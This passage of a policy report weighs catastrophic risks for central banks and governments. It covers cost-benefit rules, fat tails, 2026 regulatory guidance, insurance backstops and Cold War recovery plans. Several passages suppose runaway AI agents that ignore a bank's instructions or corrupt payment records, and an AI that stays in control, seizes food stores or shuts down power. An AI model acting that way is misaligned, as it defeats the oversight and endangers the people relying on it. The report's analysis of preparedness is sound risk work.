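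The table also understates the harm from nuclear war and pandemics, because it leaves out the value of lives lost and assumes that people always recover. If one nuclear war in a hundred ended civilisation for good, that would add about 0.13% to the expected loss from nuclear war.

The remaining criteria don't reduce to numbers as easily.

| Threat | Can people recover? | Can action lower the risk? | Who can act? | Overlap |
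|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign debt crisis | Yes, over years | Yes, by borrowing less | Parliaments and finance ministries | Leaves less money for any other emergency |
| AI share-price collapse | Yes | The damage more than the fall itself | Bank and market regulators | Hurts lenders; a loss of control could set it off |
| Pandemic | Nearly always | Yes, through monitoring and vaccines | Health ministries | AI could help someone design a virus |
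| Nuclear war | Partly, and perhaps never | Yes, through treaties and safer weapons | Heads of government | AI could mislead commanders |
| AI: contained incident | Yes | Yes, by limiting what agents may do | Developers and the firms that use AI | Looks like a cyberattack |
| AI: recoverable disruption | Yes, by definition | Partly | Banks, suppliers and supervisors | Could start a run or a share-price fall |
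| AI: lasting disempowerment | No | Nobody has shown how much | Governments acting together | Job losses weaken people's bargaining power |
| AI: extinction | No | Nobody has shown how much | Governments and developers | Could come through a virus or weapons |

An official with $10 billion a year to spend needs to compare how much that money would reduce the expected loss from each threat. The first table puts the expected loss from debt crises at about $150 billion a year, so cutting the chance of a crisis by a tenth would reduce it by $15 billion. The expected loss from extinction is $2 trillion a year, so the same money would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1/133 of its current level to achieve the same reduction. No record of past programmes shows whether $10 billion a year could do that.

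### Why large catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Governments usually assess each danger separately and approve any programme whose benefits exceed its costs. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can lead to seriously bad decisions when several programmes are each large enough to change living standards.

Suppose that society can remove a threat for good by giving up a fixed share of its consumption, τ, every year. Let w be the largest share it would be willing to give up for that if it dealt with no other threat. With only one threat to consider, it should pay whenever w is larger than τ. With several, Martin and Pindyck first convert both numbers into units of wellbeing:

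benefit B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

cost K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

Here η is the same measure as γ in the Ramsey rule (how quickly extra money loses its value), and the formulas apply when it is above 1. Society should then choose the set of threats for which this ratio is highest:

(1 + the sum of the benefits) / (the product of 1 + K for each threat removed)

Benefits add up, whereas costs multiply. In a hypothetical example, η is 2 and society faces three identical threats. Society would give up 30% of its consumption to remove any one of them, and removing one costs 20%. Each threat removed adds 1/0.7 − 1 ≈ 0.43 to the benefit term and multiplies the cost term by 1 + K = 1/0.8 = 1.25.

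| Threats removed | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One | 1.43 / 1.25 ≈ 1.14 |
| Two | 1.86 / 1.56 ≈ 1.19 |
| Three | 2.29 / 1.95 ≈ 1.17 |

The best choice is to remove two of the threats and live with the third, although removing any one of them would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Paying to remove two leaves people with 64% of their former consumption, and giving up another fifth of that would hurt them more than giving up a fifth did when they were richer.

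Whether a threat from AI is worth removing can therefore depend on what society does about other threats. Suppose society would give up 50% of consumption to remove the AI threat, and doing so would cost 45%. On its own, this is worth doing, with a ratio of 1.10. But if there are also three smaller threats, and society would give up 15% to remove each one at a cost of 5%, removing only those three gives a ratio of 1.31. Removing the AI threat as well lowers the ratio to 1.19, so doing so is no longer worthwhile.

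Most real programmes, such as a few billion dollars for AI testing or for vaccines, are small enough to judge separately. If removing each of three identical threats were worth 0.3% of consumption and cost 0.2%, society should remove them all. Jones's main result of 15.8% of GDP a year is too large to judge this way, because a country that also spent on that scale against pandemics and nuclear war would have much less left for everything else.

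The rule treats threats as unrelated, though AI could cause a pandemic or help stop one. It also needs a figure for w, the most that people would pay to prevent a catastrophe. If a catastrophe could push consumption close to zero, w approaches everything they have, and the rule cannot rank two such threats.

### Weitzman's argument about extreme losses

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought this might be normal for badly understood dangers. In a 2009 paper on climate change, he proposed what he called the dismal theorem. People have never observed the most extreme outcomes and have too little data to rule them out, so the probabilities they should assign fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss has no limit, and people should be willing to pay almost anything to avoid the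 danger.

A simplified version uses consumption that halves again and again, with the harm doubling each time. Say there is a 1% chance of a single halving, which does 1 unit of harm. If each further halving is only a tenth as likely as the one before, the expected harm is:

0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 2 + 0.0001 × 4 + … = 0.0125

The rarest disasters add almost nothing. If each further halving is half as likely, the sum is different:

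0.01 × 1 + 0.005 × 2 + 0.0025 × 4 + … = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + …

Every step adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. An analyst who ignored events less likely than one in a million would miss most of the harm, and she could not tell from the available data which of the two sums applied.

The main criticism is that the infinity comes from an assumption about wellbeing. William Nordhaus argued in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, one of which is that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if that were true, because they accept small risks of death for a finite price.

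The expected harm becomes finite once there is a limit on the harm any one disaster can do. In the example, with slowly falling probabilities, it is about 0.086 with a limit of 100 units and about 0.15 with a limit of 10,000. These are about 7 and 12 times the figure for quickly falling probabilities. That is a good reason to take a fat tail seriously, but not to spend without limit. Weitzman knew that some limit on harm was needed and considered using the value of a statistical life to set it. But nobody has a reliable figure for the value of civilisation, and he worried that the result would depend heavily on the figure the analyst chose.

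The theorem also can't be used to rank threats, since AI, nuclear war and engineered viruses could all have infinite expected losses. Nor does it identify measures that make the worst outcomes less likely. Leigh notes that Jones's case for spending on AI safety doesn't rely on the theorem, though it supports a similar conclusion. That makes Jones's case stronger, because it uses a finite estimate whose inputs critics can challenge.

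### Whether unlikely disasters distract from likely ones

Some people think central banks should leave these dangers alone. Supervisors have limited staff, so work on extinction risk leaves less time for bank loans. Debt crises happen every decade, and officials know how to make them milder. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, so officials could also use the subject to justify almost any policy they like.

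Critics made the same case about climate change. The economist John Cochrane argued in 2021 that it was a real problem but not a threat to the financial system over any period that regulators could sensibly plan for, and that "climate financial risk" was a way to steer lending without asking voters. In 2023 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, said the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker" unless a law required it. In January 2025 the Fed left an international network of central banks working on climate risk because it thought the work had spread beyond its legal mandate.

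Central bankers look two or three years ahead when they set interest rates and perhaps ten when they consider financial stability. In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued that by the time climate change became a pressing danger to the financial system, it might be too late to prevent it. His argument applies more strongly to AI, because AI is changing much faster than the climate and a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to act later.

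People can argue for giving irreversible losses more weight without claiming that they are likely. A central bank can correct a bad interest-rate decision at its next meeting, but no later generation can reverse an extinction. Leigh adds that experience doesn't reliably lead governments to prepare, even for disasters that recur. Governments had warning from SARS, Ebola and Zika before 2020, but many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests when Covid-19 arrived.

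Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three online experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read about extinction from AI worried more about it, but they didn't worry less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens the claim that worry about extinction distracts from present harms, at least among the public. It doesn't settle the matter for a supervisor with a fixed budget, who has to take staff and money from other risks to work on this one.

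The critics' point about mandates is the stronger of their two objections. If a central bank thought that AI development was moving too fast, it could make banks hold more capital against loans to data centres. That might reduce the danger, but it would be an industrial policy that no parliament had voted for, made by officials whom voters can't remove. The bank could also lose some of the independence it needs to control inflation. The objection does not apply to a runaway agent that corrupts payment records, since protecting payments is plainly a central bank's job, whatever the cause of the threat.

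Critics are right that extinction is outside a central bank's mandate, but their opponents are also right that somebody has to deal with it. The mandate argument doesn't count against another institution ranking the worst outcomes highly.

### Two lists

A central bank should rank the threats that its own tools can affect, using a horizon of about ten years, and it can assume that an economy will still exist afterwards. In late 2026, debt stress and a fall in AI share prices belonged at the top, since both were plausible within a year or two and each could make the other worse. A failure at a shared technology supplier ranked just below them. A recoverable disruption caused by runaway AI belongs alongside the supplier failure, because the damage would spread in the same way.

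The risk deserves less weight than a cyberattack while few firms let AI agents act alone, as in the British survey, but its weight should increase as more firms do so. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) sets out a programme of about this scope for the International Monetary Fund. He wants closer oversight of AI in trading and lending, a better map of which firms depend on which models and suppliers, and more cooperation on cyber defence. These measures all address disruptions that people can recover from.

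A government has to rank all threats, including those that would leave no financial system to protect. It can pass laws that bind AI developers, sign treaties and command the armed forces. Permanent loss of control belongs near the top of its list, next to nuclear war and pandemics. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, which imply about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The panel's figures for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity were 0.14% a year if progress is rapid and 0.03% if it is slow. These probabilities are similar, but the minimum death toll for the AI catastrophe is about eighty times as high.

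A government that trusts the sceptics' figure could reasonably rank AI lower, but it would still have to make that decision openly. A finance ministry that reads only central banks' reports might never realise it has a decision to make. Central banks can help by telling the government about problems they see first, such as AI agents that didn't follow a bank's instructions or a supplier that half the country's lenders couldn't replace.

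## Preparing for the outcomes that can be survived

A bank can prepare for a week without its AI supplier but not for human extinction. The evidence on preparation comes from official letters and draft guidance from 2026, a few large computer failures, public insurance schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and American plans for restarting an economy after nuclear war.

### Which measures suit which outcome

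David Bailey explains in *Building a banking regime for the future* that capital absorbs losses, lets a bank keep serving customers in a downturn, and makes any failure more orderly. He puts British banks' leverage at twenty times, or roughly £5 of capital for every £100 of assets. A runaway agent that cost such a bank 6% of its assets would bankrupt it. A bank with £10 of capital for every £100 of assets would survive the same loss, but it still wouldn't know which customers' balances were right.

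The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began by rebuilding bank capital after the 2008 crisis. Committee member Liz Oakes explains in *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world* that the committee has since paid more attention to whether payments, lending and insurance would continue when technology fails.

| Outcome | What helps | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | Strict limits on what agents may do, and a way to cut them off from outside | The agent has already reached other firms |
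| Recoverable disruption | Capital, emergency lending, circuit breakers, trusted copies of records, staff who can work by hand | Nobody can establish what the records should say, or supplies run out before the repair is finished |
| Lasting disempowerment | Laws and safeguards adopted beforehand | People can no longer enforce them |
| Extinction | Prevention only | Prevention fails |

Some preparations help with more than one outcome. Staff who can run payments by hand would shorten a recoverable disruption. They would also make lasting disempowerment slightly harder, because they could refuse to work for AI systems that still needed them.

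### What authorities asked for in 2026

Andrew Bailey's August letter to G20 ministers covered both preparation and prevention. Martin reports that Bailey told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, or in technology they share. He also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", by reinstalling everything on empty machines. Britain's 2026 National Risk Register describes a case in which firms would need that ability. Attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives, restoration takes years, and people who no longer trust their balances withdraw their money.

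Bailey wrote in a letter that many countries have no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*. The FSB (2026) summary of the letter adds that authorities should support safe release "on a global basis". Of the requests financial authorities made that year, the call for safe release could do the most to make a permanent loss of control less likely, because a bank can't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. But the FSB can't force any country to adopt such protocols, and finance ministers rarely supervise AI developers.

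The European Central Bank made more detailed demands of the banks it supervises directly, which number 110 (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). On 7 July its chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, gave them until 31 October to submit action plans (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). She wanted banks to repair software flaws faster, detect intruders sooner and check their suppliers. Over the longer term, they should test their backups and rehearse for destructive attacks and the loss of a cloud service. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on computer risks from September to February to free up staff for this work.

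Buch was writing about attackers who use AI, but some of her advice would also restrain a bank's own agent. For example, she recommends watching for threats from inside the network and giving each user and program only the access it needs. She mentions banks' own use of AI only briefly, though, and doesn't ask how they would stop an agent that ignored instructions.

British regulators published draft cyber resilience guidance on 19 November, after firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years. According to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026), the regulators expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems without relying on backups that an attacker may have altered. The proposals create no new rules, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On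 Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026), and firms can comment until 26 February 2027.

Firms would also have to test whether they could recover while a supplier was compromised or unavailable. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes a senior manager who relied on a supplier's assurances that were partly statements of intent. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, found that he had not taken reasonable steps. The description matches the former chief information officer of TSB, whom the authority fined £81,620 in 2023 after the bank's new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts.

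Treating a runaway agent as a cyberattack works less well when a bank investigates what happened. A&O Shearman notes that firms are starting to use AI tools to examine attacks faster, and that errors in the tools' output can end up in reports to regulators. If the bank suspects its own AI agents, it may have to investigate without any tool that uses the same model. None of the three authorities' requests clearly covers that case.

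### What a good exercise would test

Financial firms already rehearse disasters together. Protiviti's *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VIII After-Action Report* describes a three-day exercise, organised by an American securities industry association, in which more than 1,000 participants dealt with a category 5 hurricane and several other simultaneous crises. Joint exercises can show whether firms and officials know whom to call. But a bank has to test its own staff and systems to find out whether it could manage without AI.

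Working by hand is the easiest part to test. In CIR Magazine's *Incoming FCA rules prompt call to test cyber response*, Chris Butler of Databarracks, which sells recovery services, recommends practising in "manual or minimum operating conditions". Suppose a bank's AI resolves 20,000 mismatched payments a day, and the bank has 50 people who can each resolve 60. They would clear 3,000 a day, leaving a backlog of 170,000 after ten working days. The bank would discover this shortfall on the first afternoon of an exercise. It could then train more people, or at least decide in advance to handle wages and benefits first.

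Restoring trusted records is harder to rehearse because staff first have to find out which records they can trust. Suppose one entry in 10,000 is wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding even one error, they would need to check about 30,000 entries chosen at random:

1 − 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Each check has to use something the agent couldn't have changed, such as another bank's records or a customer's printed statement. A good exercise would include secretly altered entries in a test copy of the accounts and measure how long staff took to notice them and find the last clean backup.

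Keeping clean copies makes this much easier. British regulators found in October 2025 that firms were developing the ability to restore data from backups that nobody can alter, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication*. In the United States, banks in the Sheltered Harbor scheme store customers' account data every night in a common format, cut off from their ordinary networks. But a stored copy will still contain any errors that an agent made before the bank stored it.

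The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its systems after the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017. It had lost every copy of the data that controlled access to its network except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Staff booked cargo by hand and reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. This is encouraging evidence that a large company can rebuild from empty machines, but Maersk needed luck, and it knew that the danger came from outside the company.

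The last thing to test is whether a bank can operate without a shared AI provider. In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam (2025) used Finnish payment data to simulate cyberattacks. Banks were most likely to end the day short of cash when an attack hit a major bank, or several banks through a common supplier. An attack on the central payment system did less harm, because the system could queue payments and settle them with less cash.

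A bank that tests its backup provider while other banks stay with the main one may get a misleadingly good result. If the main provider serves 60% of banks and the backup serves 20%, the backup would need four times its usual capacity to serve them all. The two providers might also rent the same data centres. Banks that share a provider should therefore test together, by all switching away from it on the same day. This would be more expensive than a test at one bank, but much more realistic.

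### Why private insurance covers little of this

Insurance works best when losses hit only a few customers at a time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. On average it pays 100 claims a year, or $1 billion. If the failures are unrelated, the number of claims will rarely exceed 130, so $1.3 billion is almost always enough to pay them.

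If all 10,000 companies use the same model and fail together, the insurer's average payout is still $1 billion a year. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. It therefore has to hold almost $100 billion in capital, and investors might want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk. That adds about $5 billion a year, so each company would pay roughly $600,000 for a policy with an expected payout of $100,000. If the failures were unrelated, each would pay a little over $100,000.

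Insurers don't have enough capital to cover the largest losses. The insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. That is about a third of the $2.2 trillion loss in the mildest Lloyd's payments case, and it also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers keep much of their capital in bonds and shares, which would probably lose value in the same disruption.

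Insurers have responded by excluding risks that could affect many customers at once. Merck, an American drug company, claimed $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack. Western governments blamed Russia for the attack, and Merck's insurers refused to pay because they considered it an act of war. Merck won in court and later settled with the insurers still contesting the claim. From March 2023 Lloyd's required its members' cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

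The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An Aon executive told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an error by one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once.

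Insurance is still useful for contained incidents. In LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, names cyber insurance as one way the financial sector can help tackle cyber threats. But a bank that relies on an insurance payout after a disruption as large as the one in the Lloyd's study is probably making a mistake.

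### Public backstops and compulsory cover

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers couldn't cover a risk alone. Under America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a nuclear power station buys $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do.

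Cristian Trout argued in two 2024 papers that developers of frontier AI should have to carry insurance too, and that the state should cover catastrophes that private insurers can't. Developers would pay the state fees based on experts' estimates of the risk they create, so safer developers would pay less. The nuclear scheme also gives each owner a reason to care about its competitors' safety, because all the owners pay for an accident at one plant.

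There are good objections to applying this scheme to AI. Reactors have similar designs, and engineers had years of data about their faults, while experts' estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A scheme with a handful of developers could also raise much less from its members than one with 95 reactors. And a cap on what a company owes can encourage it to take risks, since taxpayers or victims bear the rest of the loss.

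After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them over $30 billion, American insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies, and in 2002 Congress created a public backstop. Insurers must now offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large attack, each insurer first pays claims worth up to 20% of its annual premiums, and the government pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. Damage caused by a runaway AI agent probably wouldn't qualify, because the law covers acts by individuals who are trying to coerce the public or the government, and perhaps no individual intended the damage.

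A backstop for AI would therefore need its own definition of a covered event. If that definition required proof that nobody had directed the agent, banks could wait years for their money while investigators looked for a culprit. It would be simpler to cover any long payment failure, whatever the cause.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts use ordinary accidents to punish developers for catastrophic risks they had taken. Say that releasing a model carried a 10% chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe for which nobody could ever collect damages. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. Since a court gets to hear a case only one time in ten, it would have to add $10 billion to the damages when it did:

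(0.0001 × $10 trillion) / 0.10 = $10 billion

This could make developers more careful before a catastrophe, which compensation afterwards can't do. But a jury would have to estimate the 0.01%, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. In this example they would be a hundred times the actual harm. Weil wants compulsory insurance so that developers could pay such awards, though insurers that exclude chatbot errors are unlikely to sell it.

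### Cold War plans for restarting an economy

American financial planning for nuclear war is the closest precedent for preparing money and banks for near-total catastrophe. In 1969 the Federal Reserve opened a bunker near Culpeper, Virginia, where it stored several billion dollars in banknotes to replace cash in the eastern half of the country. The bunker also held the computers that handled payments between banks, and it could house 540 people for a month. The Federal Reserve removed the cash in 1988.

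In 1961 the Treasury prepared an emergency banking regulation that would have kept surviving banks open after an attack but barred customers from withdrawing cash to hoard it. Officials also encouraged banks to keep duplicate records far from likely targets. These plans assumed that people would still accept dollars and that a government would still exist to enforce the rules.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, studied whether an economy would survive a nuclear war. Herman Kahn estimated in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that recovery would take ten years if 20 million Americans died and a century if 160 million did. In a 1963 RAND study, Sidney Winter described the first months as a race to rebuild production before surviving stocks ran out.

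Suppose survivors need 100 units of goods a month and have 300 in store. If they produce 40 units in the first month and 10 more each month after that, they use 210 from the stores before production meets their needs. If they start at 20 units with the same monthly increase, the stores are empty after five months. In the sixth month they produce 70 units, 30 too few, and hungry people may not be able to keep raising output, so a slightly worse start can turn recovery into collapse.

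Another RAND economist, Jack Hirshleifer, studied past disasters, including the Black Death and the Russian civil war. He found that societies usually recovered if their governments could keep or restore property rights and markets. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. The king called off a parliament, but his government could still issue and enforce orders. By June 1349 his council had ordered that wages stay at their old level, and local justices enforced this against surviving workers, who could otherwise have charged more for their scarce labour.

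Medieval England was easier to restart than a modern country, because most people grew food with simple tools. Winter calculated what survivors could produce if they were well organised, but did not address whether anyone would organise them. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that the effects of nuclear war that researchers could not calculate, such as political and social breakdown, were at least as important as the effects they could. In *Life After Nuclear War* (1982), Arthur Katz argued that losing a few essential industries could hold back all the others. In 1983 climate scientists warned that smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests, a risk the earlier studies had not considered.

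The Bank of Japan's Hiroshima branch reopened two days after the atomic bomb and shared its building with banks that had lost theirs. This gives only limited reason for optimism, because most of Japan was still functioning and could send help. A national catastrophe would leave far fewer people able to do so.

The Cold War studies are relevant to a loss of control in which an AI system caused mass deaths, for example through an engineered disease, and people then regained control. Such a disaster could leave factories intact while killing the people who knew how to run them, so a list of where skilled workers live might be more useful than a stock of banknotes. The studies offer little guidance on lasting disempowerment, because they assume that survivors would decide what to rebuild once the bombs stopped falling. An AI system still in control could take the food stores or shut down the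 power stations again.

### Signs that a plan is inadequate

A backup that depends on the same provider as the original can be lost along with it. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the cloud system of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, including the duplicate meant to protect it. Members couldn't use their online accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered partly because it also kept copies with another company. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean state data centre destroyed an online drive holding civil servants' files. The government had no outside backup because the drive was considered too large to copy.

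Financial firms told British regulators that they struggled to keep an accurate map of the systems they depend on, according to the FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025*. Some now map only the systems behind their most important services. This is a sensible compromise, but a bank with an incomplete map may not know that its fraud checks and its backup payment system use the same AI model.

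A supervisor could learn a good deal from a few requests:

- Show the plan on paper. If staff can read it only on the network, they may lose it along with everything else.
- Name the person who can disconnect the AI system at 3 am on a Sunday, and that person's deputy.
- Restore last month's accounts on empty machines, without help from the usual supplier.
- Produce the staff who would do the work by hand, and check that they have done it within the past year.
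- Show what went wrong in the last exercise. If nothing did, it was probably too easy.

A government should also check how much of its plan takes effect only after people have lost control. For extinction and lasting disempowerment, the plan needs to name an official who can stop a developer from training or releasing a model, and specify what evidence would justify doing so.
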